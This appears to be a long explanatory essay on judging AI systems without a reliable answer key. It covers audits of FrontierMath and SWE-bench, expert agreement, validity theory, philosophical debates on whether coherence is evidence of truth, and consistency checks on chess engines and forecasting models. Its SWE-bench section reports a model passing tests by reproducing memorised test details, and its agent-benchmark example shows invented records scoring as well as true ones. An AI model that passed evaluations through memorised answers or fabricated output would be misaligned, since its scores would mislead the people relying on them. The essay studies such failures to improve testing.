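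A tester who knows h can solve the formula for a, but only if the errors really are independent. If they may not be, the general version is:

measured agreement = a + h − 1 + 2c

Here c is the share of questions that both the system and the key get wrong. An 86% score against a 90% accurate key could come from a system that is right 96% of the time and shares none of the key's errors, or from one that is right 76% of the time and shares all of them.

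Errors can overlap without copying, because some questions are hard for everybody. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts labelling texts agreed 93% of the time where language models also agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Suppose half of a test is easy, and the system and the key both get all of it right. On the hard half, each is right 70% of the time, independently. Both are then 85% accurate, and they agree on 79% of the questions. A tester who put the key's 85% accuracy and the 79% agreement into the first formula would conclude that the system is 91% accurate.

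### Three audits

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked for the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores, and released the corrected version on 12 June. The review covered all 350 problems, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Some errors may be in a question's wording rather than its answer, so the answer key may have been more than 58% accurate.

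The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from bug reports and feature requests in open-source software. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests written by the project's own programmers. These tests are the answer key, and the model does not see them. Three engineers checked each of the 500 tasks before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that is not in the task description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another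 26, the tests check for things that are not in the task description, such as fixes for three bugs when only one is described.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, and there may be more. Checking only failed tasks is a good way to find tests that reject right answers, but mostly misses tests that accept wrong ones.

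The audit also found behavior close to that of the system that copies the key. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning trace included that parameter and the software version that introduced it. All the frontier models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks, so at least part of the test was in their training data.

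OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro but withdrew that advice in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and counted 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these counts and leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks the filter did not flag.

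Some of the faulty tests were too weak, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents picked it in 4.1%. Judging by the scores, broken tasks do not always cause failures. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed 19.7%, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. Its examples are still easy to check, because anyone can open the code and see that get_annotation is missing from the task.

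An audit can also go wrong without anybody noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe faults in their own check of five safety benchmarks. They changed the labels on the answer options to see whether scores stayed stable, but the scoring program built its questions from a separate file that did not include the change. On two benchmarks every "changed" question was identical to the original, so stable scores would have looked like evidence that relabeling had no effect. They introduced another fault while repairing the first and found it only by inspecting the raw outputs.

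### Experts as the standard

Nobody can write the answer key to an open-ended research question in advance, so testers ask experts to judge the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agent could not look up the findings because the papers were still unpublished. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions. They were unusually well-informed judges because they had spent months on the same questions.

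One paper got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections. One grader complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other grader found the experiments bizarre and thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to each question. Any such preference probably doesn't explain the low grades, because both graders said that the agent's first ideas resembled their own early ones. Some of the faults also aren't matters of taste, since generalising from a few failed attempts is a mistake whatever method one prefers, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

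The agent also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues say this does not show that the reviewer can recognise good research, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The human grades have the same problem, because nobody tested whether the graders would accept a good paper. A stronger test would mix the agent's paper with human papers on the same question and hide who wrote which. We also cannot learn much about newer models from two grades of one model's work. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models.

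Ordinary peer review would be a weaker standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. Even mathematicians have to decide how flawed a proof can be and still count as correct. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes graders who counted an AI's proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix. Some proofs were so borderline that the final score was uncertain.

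### How often experts agree

How often experts agree varies a great deal with the task. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists who labelled parts of AI reasoning traces agreed on 92.6% of the labels. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert teachers agreed on about 76% of the pieces of students' mathematical work they marked. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better of two research reports 5,651 times, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.

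These percentages are hard to compare, because people agree partly by chance. Two markers who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.45 for the teachers and 0.43 for the experts comparing reports. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for medical experts who checked whether an answer stated a particular claim. Alpha was 0.53 overall, 0.75 for sepsis and 0.20 for immunology, which had only 16 claims. The evaluators had decided beforehand that an adequate judge would need at least 0.80 on this question, and their experts scored below that.

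The researchers who collected the report comparisons treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on those judgements. If each comparison has a correct answer, that limit is too low. Suppose each expert is right 83% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts will agree about 72% of the time, but a perfect system will agree with one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of three about 92% of the time. So a judge model (an AI model that grades other models' output) may agree with a panel more closely than its members agree with one another. This happened in the Redpine evaluation, where the evaluators rightly took it as a sign of disagreement among the experts and did not claim that the model was a better judge.

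Disagreement limits how accurate both experts can be, as it did for the hospital's two models. If two experts give opposite answers to 20% of yes-or-no questions, the less accurate one must be wrong on at least 10%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to human experts, assuming that a correct key exists. That assumption can fail, as it did for some of the items the teachers rated. A third rater settled nearly all their disagreements, but 10 to 20 of the 150 items were ambiguous enough that experts could reasonably differ. Agreement between experts doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both can make the same mistake.

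### From a score to a claim about reasoning

Even a perfect key only shows how a system did on one set of questions. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with intelligence tests, and their answer is *validity theory*, the study of what else must be true before a score supports a conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to AI tests. In their scheme a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and bolder conclusions need more of them. Getting from a test score to the claim that a system reasons well, and then to using it, takes roughly these steps:

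1. *The system will do as well on new questions of the same kind.* The test must be independent of the system, a fair sample of such questions, and large enough.
2. *It will do as well on other reasoning tests.* Results must hold up when testers change the questions and the way they score them.
3. *Those tests capture the task.* They must cover its essential parts, and a higher score must mean better performance.
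4. *The system has the ability behind the performance.* This needs a theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, and tests that sample the behaviour the theory predicts.
5. *People should use the system for a certain purpose.* The decision rule must reflect the costs and benefits, treat groups fairly and not cause harm elsewhere.

The argument fails if any one step fails. The first step fails when a system has trained on the test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. This is not unusual. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports OpenAI's disclosure that several standard tests had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

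ImageNet, a test of image recognition, shows how the second and third steps can fail. Researchers who rebuilt the test by the original method found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images. The original scoring also accepted an answer if any of a model's five guesses matched the key. If the label in the key is "miniature schnauzer", then "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign counts as wrong, even if the picture shows a dog in a street.

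Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found a worse case in a test where AI agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The program around the model did the hard parts, such as retrying failed requests, and the scorer checked the form of the report but not whether the records were true. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues then made the models do the work themselves and compared the results with the true records, which they had because their own software generated them. Neither change was enough alone, but with both, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

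*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) concentrates on the fourth step and asks of every test whether a system without the ability could still pass. A test of reasoning would have to distinguish valid inference in new combinations from the completion of familiar patterns. Kalaitzidis also describes a circle in which researchers build systems to do well on a test, and doing well on it gradually becomes what they mean by the ability. The test for Blunt's hiring systems is a simple example of one that cannot distinguish copying from good judgement, because the systems pass by agreeing with past managers.

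This is a reasonable demand when somebody claims that a system can reason, but a company that wants correct tax returns may not care how the system produces them. It should care when it uses the system on cases unlike those in the test, where a system that completes familiar patterns is likely to fail. Kalaitzidis accepts a similar standard and says people should reject the method if it predicts behaviour in new conditions no better than ordinary benchmarks do. The worked example is an audit of one research proposal, so it does not yet show whether the method meets that standard.

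### When a flawed key can still rank systems

If errors are independent, a flawed key can still show which system is better, which is often all that testers say they want to know. Rearranging the first formula gives a score of (1 − h) + (2h − 1)a, which rises with a whenever the key is right more than half the time. But errors in the key shrink the differences between systems' scores. With a 60% accurate key, a system that is 5 points more accurate scores only 1 point higher, and the tester needs about 25 times as many questions to detect the difference as with a perfect key.

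Under the general formula, which does not assume independence, the more accurate system scores higher only if its lead in accuracy is more than twice the extra errors the other system shares with the key. The 95% accurate system leads the copier by 5 points, but the copier shares 10 points of errors with the key and the more accurate system shares only 0.5. Twice that difference is 19 points, so the copier scores 14 points higher.

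A flawed answer key still ranks systems well when they all share its errors to about the same degree. Equal sharing is plausible for models that learned from similar data and have not seen the test. It is much less plausible when one model has seen the test, or when a tester compares a model with a person.

Some evidence supports the defence. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Models also kept their order on the rebuilt ImageNet. But when experts allowed several correct labels for each image, the gaps between models narrowed, so the original key had exaggerated some of the progress.

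Rankings are least trustworthy when systems are close together. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, the top model for school grades changed in more than half of the random resamplings of the test data. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. This was a gain of 30 tasks, while GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the description.

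A correct ranking may also not be enough for someone choosing a model. The hospital with two drug-interaction models could use a 60% accurate key to find the better one. To learn whether that model is safe, the hospital would also need to know how accurate the key is and how many of the key's mistakes the model shares.

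## Whether coherence is evidence of truth

A tester who distrusts the answer key can still look at how a system's answers fit together. Suppose a model reconstructs a merchant ship's voyage from damaged records, and the dates, distances, coal bills and port fees it gives all agree. Nobody can check any of them individually, but their agreement seems to be evidence that they are right. Coherentist philosophers think all justification comes from this kind of fit. If they are right, a tester may not need an independent standard.

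### Mutual support instead of a foundation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, revised 2025), coherentists hold that a belief is justified by cohering with other beliefs. They escape the trilemma of infinite regress, bare assumption and circularity by denying that justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. They agree that arguing in a circle proves nothing, but they say that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by its place in that system.

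The American philosopher Laurence BonJour gave this answer in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). For him, a coherent system must at least be free of contradiction. It becomes more coherent as more and stronger inferences connect its beliefs, and less coherent if it contains improbable combinations, splits into unconnected groups or leaves anomalies unexplained. BonJour says little about how to weigh these factors against one another, so we often can't use his account to decide which of two systems is more coherent. Another problem is that a very coherent system can contain one belief that doesn't fit the rest, so belonging to such a system isn't enough to justify a belief.

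This is a theory of justification, which is easy to confuse with the coherence theory of truth. The latter holds that a statement is *true* because it belongs to a certain kind of coherent system. That almost removes the problem of whether coherence is evidence of truth, but it also means that the model's story about the ship would be true if it belonged to the right system, whatever the ship had done. BonJour instead thought that true statements correspond to the facts, as Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*. He therefore had to show why coherent beliefs should also correspond to the facts.

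### A crossword without clues

Critics of coherentism have two standard objections. The *isolation objection* is that coherence concerns only relations inside a system, so it's hard to see how it could be evidence about anything outside it. The *alternative systems objection* is that for any coherent system there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it.

If somebody tears the clues off a crossword, you can still fill the grid with English words that cross correctly. But you will have used no information from the setter, and your neighbour can fill the same grid just as neatly with different words. The hospital's two drug-interaction models, each of which got full marks when it graded itself, were in this position.

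Most coherentists reply by giving observation a role. BonJour gave special status to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which occur to a person without inference, as when she looks up and believes that a bus is coming. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, describes BonJour's Observation Requirement, which says that a system must contain laws that attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of these beliefs. This rules out a system that ignores the senses. On one reading of BonJour, the system must also stay coherent and stable over time, which would be hard for an invented system if unexpected observations kept arriving.

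This is a good reply to the objections, but it is unclear whether coherentism survives it. If spontaneous beliefs carry weight only because the system includes the belief that they are reliable, then a novel that describes its characters as having excellent eyesight would pass too. If they carry some weight independently of how they fit together, they are a weak foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often classify such theories as *weak foundationalism*, on which coherence can strengthen the support that beliefs already have but can't supply all of it. Olsson suspects that the Observation Requirement provides all the justification in BonJour's theory.

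BonJour later moved away from coherentism, and The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* describes him as now arguing for a Cartesian foundationalism. *A Critical Examination of BonJour's, Haack's, and Dancy's Theory of Empirical Justification* (Christias, 2015) treats his early and late positions as separate theories and argues that neither succeeds.

### Ten suspects

C. I. Lewis gave the best argument that coherence has some value as evidence. In 1946 he asked why we believe several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He answered that there are so many possible false stories that witnesses who were not telling the truth would hardly ever choose the same one.

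Suppose that one of ten equally likely suspects committed a burglary, and a witness names Ruth. The witness had a 0.5 probability of naming the real culprit and would otherwise have named one of the other nine at random, so the probability of his naming any particular innocent person was 0.5/9, or 1/18.

The odds that Ruth did it were 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio for the first witness's report is 1/2 divided by 1/18, which is 9, so the odds are now even and the probability that she did it is 0.5. If a second witness of the same kind independently names Ruth, the odds rise to 9 to 1 and the probability to 0.9. A third such report raises the probability to about 0.99, even though each witness is right only half the time.

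If the second witness instead repeats whatever the first one said, he will name Ruth whether or not she did it. The ratio for his report is then 1, and the probability of her guilt stays at 0.5. If every witness picks a name out of a hat, each names Ruth with probability 0.1 whether she is guilty or innocent, so the probability of her guilt stays at 0.1 even if fifty of them name her.

"Independent" here means what philosophers call *conditionally independent*. If we already knew who did it, hearing one witness's report would not help us predict the other's. When we don't know, the reports can still be correlated. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the second witness will name Ruth is 10%. After the first has named her, it is about 28%, because Ruth is now more likely to be guilty and guilty people get named more often. Honest witnesses who have never met should therefore agree more often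 than chance, and independence fails only if something besides the culprit's identity also makes them agree.

Even a small risk of copying makes agreement much weaker evidence of truth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every later witness repeated the first. The probability that two matching reports are true is then 0.79 instead of 0.9. With three reports it is 0.76, and with ten it is barely more than 0.5. Ten people who are each right half the time would almost never all agree without copying, so their agreement is mostly evidence that they copied.

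### Can worthless reports add up?

Lewis thought that each report needed at least slight credibility of its own. BonJour disagreed, writing that Lewis's own example of the witnesses shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He thought that if the witnesses were independent and agreed enough, the only available explanation would be that they were telling the truth.

Put in terms of probability, the dispute is about whether three statements can hold together:

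1. *Conditional independence.* Once it is settled whether the claim is true, neither report affects the probability of the other.
2. *No credibility.* Each report alone leaves the probability of the claim where it was.
3. *Justification from coherence.* The two reports together raise it.

The two reports can't change the odds. By the first statement, the odds after both reports are the prior odds multiplied by one ratio for each report. By the second, both ratios are 1, so the odds stay the same, as they did with the names out of a hat. Michael Huemer published the first proof along these lines in 1997, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different things, such as that a man owns a gun and that he is a professional criminal.

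William Roche defends BonJour by suggesting that by "no credibility" BonJour meant only that a report leaves its claim at a probability of 0.5. On that reading, the burglary example shows that BonJour was right, since each report alone leaves the claim about Ruth at 0.5 and the two together raise it to 0.9. But each report had already raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which is all the credibility Lewis required.

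Huemer later decided that his own proof was mistaken. He now proposes a different account of independence and says that a report lacks credibility if it is worthless when the other witness *does not* back it up. Two such reports can then together raise the probability of a claim. This is consistent, but Lewis's point still seems to hold. If a report is worthless without backing and valuable with it, then it is already worth a little before we hear from the second witness, because he may back it up.

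### Putting a number on coherence

Agreement between witnesses is evidence for what they say when they are independent and have some credibility. Coherentists want a general measure of coherence, on which the more coherent of two sets of reports is also more likely to be true. Lewis called a set of claims coherent (his word was "congruent") if each claim is more probable given all the others. Olsson shows that a set can meet this definition and still hardly fit together. Suppose that all and only students like parties, that all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and that very few people are both students and in their eighties. Suppose also that a murder suspect is said to be a student, to like parties, to be in his eighties and to watch birds. Each claim is more probable given the other three, but the first two are very unlikely to be true together with the last two.

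Later philosophers proposed numerical measures. Two simple ones are:

overlap = P(all the claims are true) / P(at least one is true)

Shogenji's measure = P(all the claims are true) / product of their separate probabilities

If two witnesses both name Ruth, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say "Ruth, Martin or David", the overlap is still 1 because it measures how fully the witnesses agree. Shogenji's measure falls to 3.3 because it measures how striking their agreement is, and agreeing on three names is less striking than agreeing on one.

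Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that no measure of coherence could track truth. Adding a claim that explains the others can make a set more coherent, but the larger set is never more likely to be entirely true than the original. For example, the claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly fit together better once we add that Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two, because there are fewer penguins than flightless birds.

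A longer, more coherent story can be more probable than a shorter one if its claims have been reported, because the reports are evidence. Suppose Tweety is one of 100 animals in a small zoo: 49 birds that fly, 49 mammals that do not, one penguin and one ostrich. Each of three independent informants is four times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false. After the first two report that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, the probability that both claims are true is about 8%. After the third reports that Tweety is a penguin, the probability that all three are true is about 14%. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, calls judging coherence by claims that nobody has reported the "propositional fallacy". A well-made novel is not a counterexample to the view that coherence is evidence of truth, since nobody offers it as a set of independent reports.

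### The impossibility results

Even so, two separate proofs show that the general measure coherentists wanted does not exist. Both rely on assumptions favorable to coherentism, namely that sources are independent, that each has some credibility, and that comparisons hold reliability fixed. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the sources report, not on how reliable the sources are.

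Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compare two sets of three claims. Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the claim is false, divided by the probability if it is true. Reliability is 1 − x, so a source with reliability 0.9 is ten times as likely to report a true claim as a false one. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the probabilities, before any reports, that none, one, two or three of the claims are false, then:

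P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: none false | 5% | 5% |
| One false | 30% | 20% |
| Two false | 10% | 70% |
| Three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.9 | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with reliability 0.5 | 17% | 15% |

Highly reliable sources would seldom make two mistakes at once, so the risk is mainly that exactly one claim was false, which was less likely in Set B. Less reliable sources could well make two mistakes, and Set B had a 70% chance of containing two false claims. So a measure that rates A as more coherent is wrong when sources are highly reliable, and one that rates B as more coherent is wrong when they are less reliable.

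Olsson reaches a similar conclusion with just two witnesses who say the same thing. Each is either completely reliable, with probability r, or merely guessing, and nobody knows which. If the claim had probability h beforehand, then after both reports its probability is:

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

In the ten-suspect example, suppose the witnesses agree on either "Ruth" (h = 0.1) or "Ruth, Martin or David" (h = 0.3). If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, the specific claim is more probable, at 93% against 89% for the vague one. If the chance is only 10%, the vague claim is more probable, at 45% against 33%. Agreement on a specific claim is hard to explain as luck, so it counts strongly in the claim's favour when the witnesses have a fair chance of being reliable. When they are very probably guessing, the specific claim's lower starting probability matters more.

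A measure that rates either pair as more coherent will therefore be wrong at one level or the other. Olsson proves that this holds for *any* measure that distinguishes between cases in which two witnesses agree completely. The theorem does not cover the overlap measure, but only because that measure gives all such cases a score of 1, and it fails in other cases. If two people both report seeing a die land on one, their overlap is perfect. If 99 people say it landed on one and another says "one or two", the overlap is only 0.5, though their evidence is much better.

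Bovens and Hartmann's proof gives both sets the same starting probability that all their claims are true, while Olsson's lets this probability vary because he thinks it is too closely tied to coherence to separate from it. Olsson also objects that a measure could escape Bovens and Hartmann's example by rating A and B as equally coherent. Whether this works depends on the definition used. It fails under the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bovens and Hartmann, which requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable, because A and B are not equally probable.

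### How defenders answer

Bovens and Hartmann keep the notion of coherence but drop the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. A set of symptoms that all point to one disease is plainly more coherent than a set that rarely occurs together, but other sets are connected in such complicated ways that neither seems more coherent than the other. This is plausible for A and B, but less plausible for Ruth's two witnesses, where the problem arises even though everyone agrees completely.

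Other defenders question the premises. Huemer objects to defining independence as conditional independence. Some would hold more things fixed in the comparison, though holding enough fixed eventually makes coherence track truth by definition. Ted Poston argues that the proof against BonJour depends on the use of probability theory and does not apply to a theory such as Paul Thagard's, which starts from how well claims explain one another. Olsson doubts that changing the framework would avoid his result, because the contents of reports do not determine how likely the reports are to be true, however one scores the contents.

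A third group accepts the results but still finds coherence useful. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases, for almost every well-known measure of coherence. So coherence could be a useful rule of thumb, though not a guarantee. Incoherence is also often a good reason to think again, since beliefs that contradict one another cannot all be true. And agreement can be evidence about the witnesses' reliability as well as about the crime. In Olsson's model, if each witness starts with a 10% chance of being reliable, hearing two of them name Ruth raises that chance to about 17%.

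*Against Coherence* (Huemer, 2006), a review of Olsson's book of the same title, summarizes the book's findings that high coherence cannot secure a high probability of truth and that greater coherence does not in general make truth more likely, even with other things equal. The burglary example is compatible with these findings. Two witnesses raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, but we could calculate that only because we knew how accurate they were and that they had not conferred.

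### What agreement needs

The sources must each have *some credibility*. In the burglary example, a witness must be more likely to name Ruth if she did it than if she did not. Lewis, who was interested mainly in memory, thought it enough to know that a recollection had some credibility, without knowing how much. Olsson replies that the amount matters because it determines how much agreement we need. If each witness names the culprit 12% of the time instead of 50%, which is barely better than chance, two matching reports make the probability that Ruth did it only 0.14, and it would take 22 to reach 0.9. A tester who knows only that her sources are better than chance therefore can't tell whether two matching reports are enough or she needs 22.

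The witnesses must also have *some independence*. If one witness slightly influences another, the evidence is weaker but still counts. Witnesses can also lose their independence without speaking to each other, for example if both saw the burglar through the same fogged window.

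## Testing AI systems for consistency

In a *consistency check*, the tester asks a system several related questions and compares the answers with one another instead of with an answer key. If two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are true, because answers from the same system are not independent.

### Finding errors without a key

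Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this as a way to test systems that people cannot mark, either because the systems are better than people or because nobody knows the answers yet. The tester first finds a relation between questions that fixes a relation between their true answers. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so its probability of surviving must be at least as high as its probability of winning. In general:

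if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the questions, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds for their true answers

The tester then looks for questions where P holds but the system's answers break Q. At least one of those answers must be wrong.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a bill will pass this year and 0.4 that it will not. Exactly one of these will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 1, but the model's add up to 1.1. At least one forecast is therefore off by 0.05 or more, though we can't tell which. Someone who used these probabilities as prices for a $1 ticket on each outcome would also lose money, because they would pay $1.10 for the two tickets and always get back $1.

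Lowering both forecasts by 0.05 removes the contradiction and makes them more accurate in total, whether or not the bill passes. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of these squared errors is the *Brier score*, and lower is better. If the bill passes, the change reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.25 to 0.245, and if it fails, from 0.85 to 0.845. The gain is tiny and holds only for the two forecasts together. If the bill passes, 0.65 is a less accurate answer to the first question than 0.7.

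A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes this check every time, although its forecasts are useless.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess programs are a good test case because they play far better than people, yet a beginner can see that certain positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the position's value. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it.

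Leela's ratings were usually close, but they differed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of 200,000 rotated or reflected boards and for 0.05% of 400,000 forced moves. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move after which its estimate fell to 0%. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues searched for bad cases instead of picking boards at random, they found up to nine times as many large failures. A low failure rate on random inputs therefore doesn't mean that failures would be hard for an opponent to find.

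A failed consistency check proves that a system has made a mistake, but it doesn't measure how good the system is overall. The chess engine Leela fails some of these checks and still beats every human player.

Two language models from 2023 did much worse at forecasting. This table gives the share of tests on which each model's violation exceeded 0.2, on scales that run from 0 to 1:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
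|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move the right way | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For the Bayes' rule check in the last row, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just 0.04 counts as a violation of 0.2. Scores can therefore be compared within a row but not between rows, and the last row does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 hardly improved at harder reasoning.

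They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether to grant bail. For 78 of them (5%), the model denied bail on the real record but granted it when the record was made worse, for instance by turning a misdemeanour into a felony. This check doesn't require knowing who deserves bail, only agreeing that a worse record should not help a suspect. Such checks therefore suit sentencing and hiring, where the only answer key is past human decisions. However, a system that denies bail to everyone would pass this check.

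### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

If inconsistent forecasters also tend to be inaccurate, a tester could use consistency to compare models years before anybody knows the outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this relationship with ten checks and two sets of questions, one from prediction markets and one from news articles. The questions had all resolved after the models' training data ended, so the paper could compare each model's accuracy, measured by Brier score, with how badly it violated the checks.

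The best predictor of accuracy was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(A and B). Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent models were slightly less accurate. All ten checks together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. A second way of measuring violations gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. The sample was small, and some of the correlation reflects the fact that better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

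Going by their formulas, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the two on conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and one that adds the probabilities of two events that can't both happen. This helps to explain why the two conditional checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on both sets of questions. It also suggests preferring checks that a forecaster with no knowledge would fail.

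In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models 14 related questions about a stock's next-day return in each of 100 cases. They measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked at the model's probabilities. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the combined range. Betting on the two parts and against the combined range earns about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does.

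Models with more coherent forecasts were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But large differences in coherence went with only small differences in accuracy, since the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

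Results also depend on how testers ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked their main model all 14 questions at once, its incoherence almost vanished. Its incoherence rose when they asked the questions one at a time and added that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the model's answers were the same on all five attempts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple consistency checks across the possible outcomes of a single event. A tester who wants to know how a model will treat separate users should ask each question in a separate session.

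Removing contradictions between a model's forecasts does not reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues made one model's forecasts more consistent without reliably improving their accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts. Using a language model with no special training removed every measured violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to a nearby consistent set improved the score by 2.8%.

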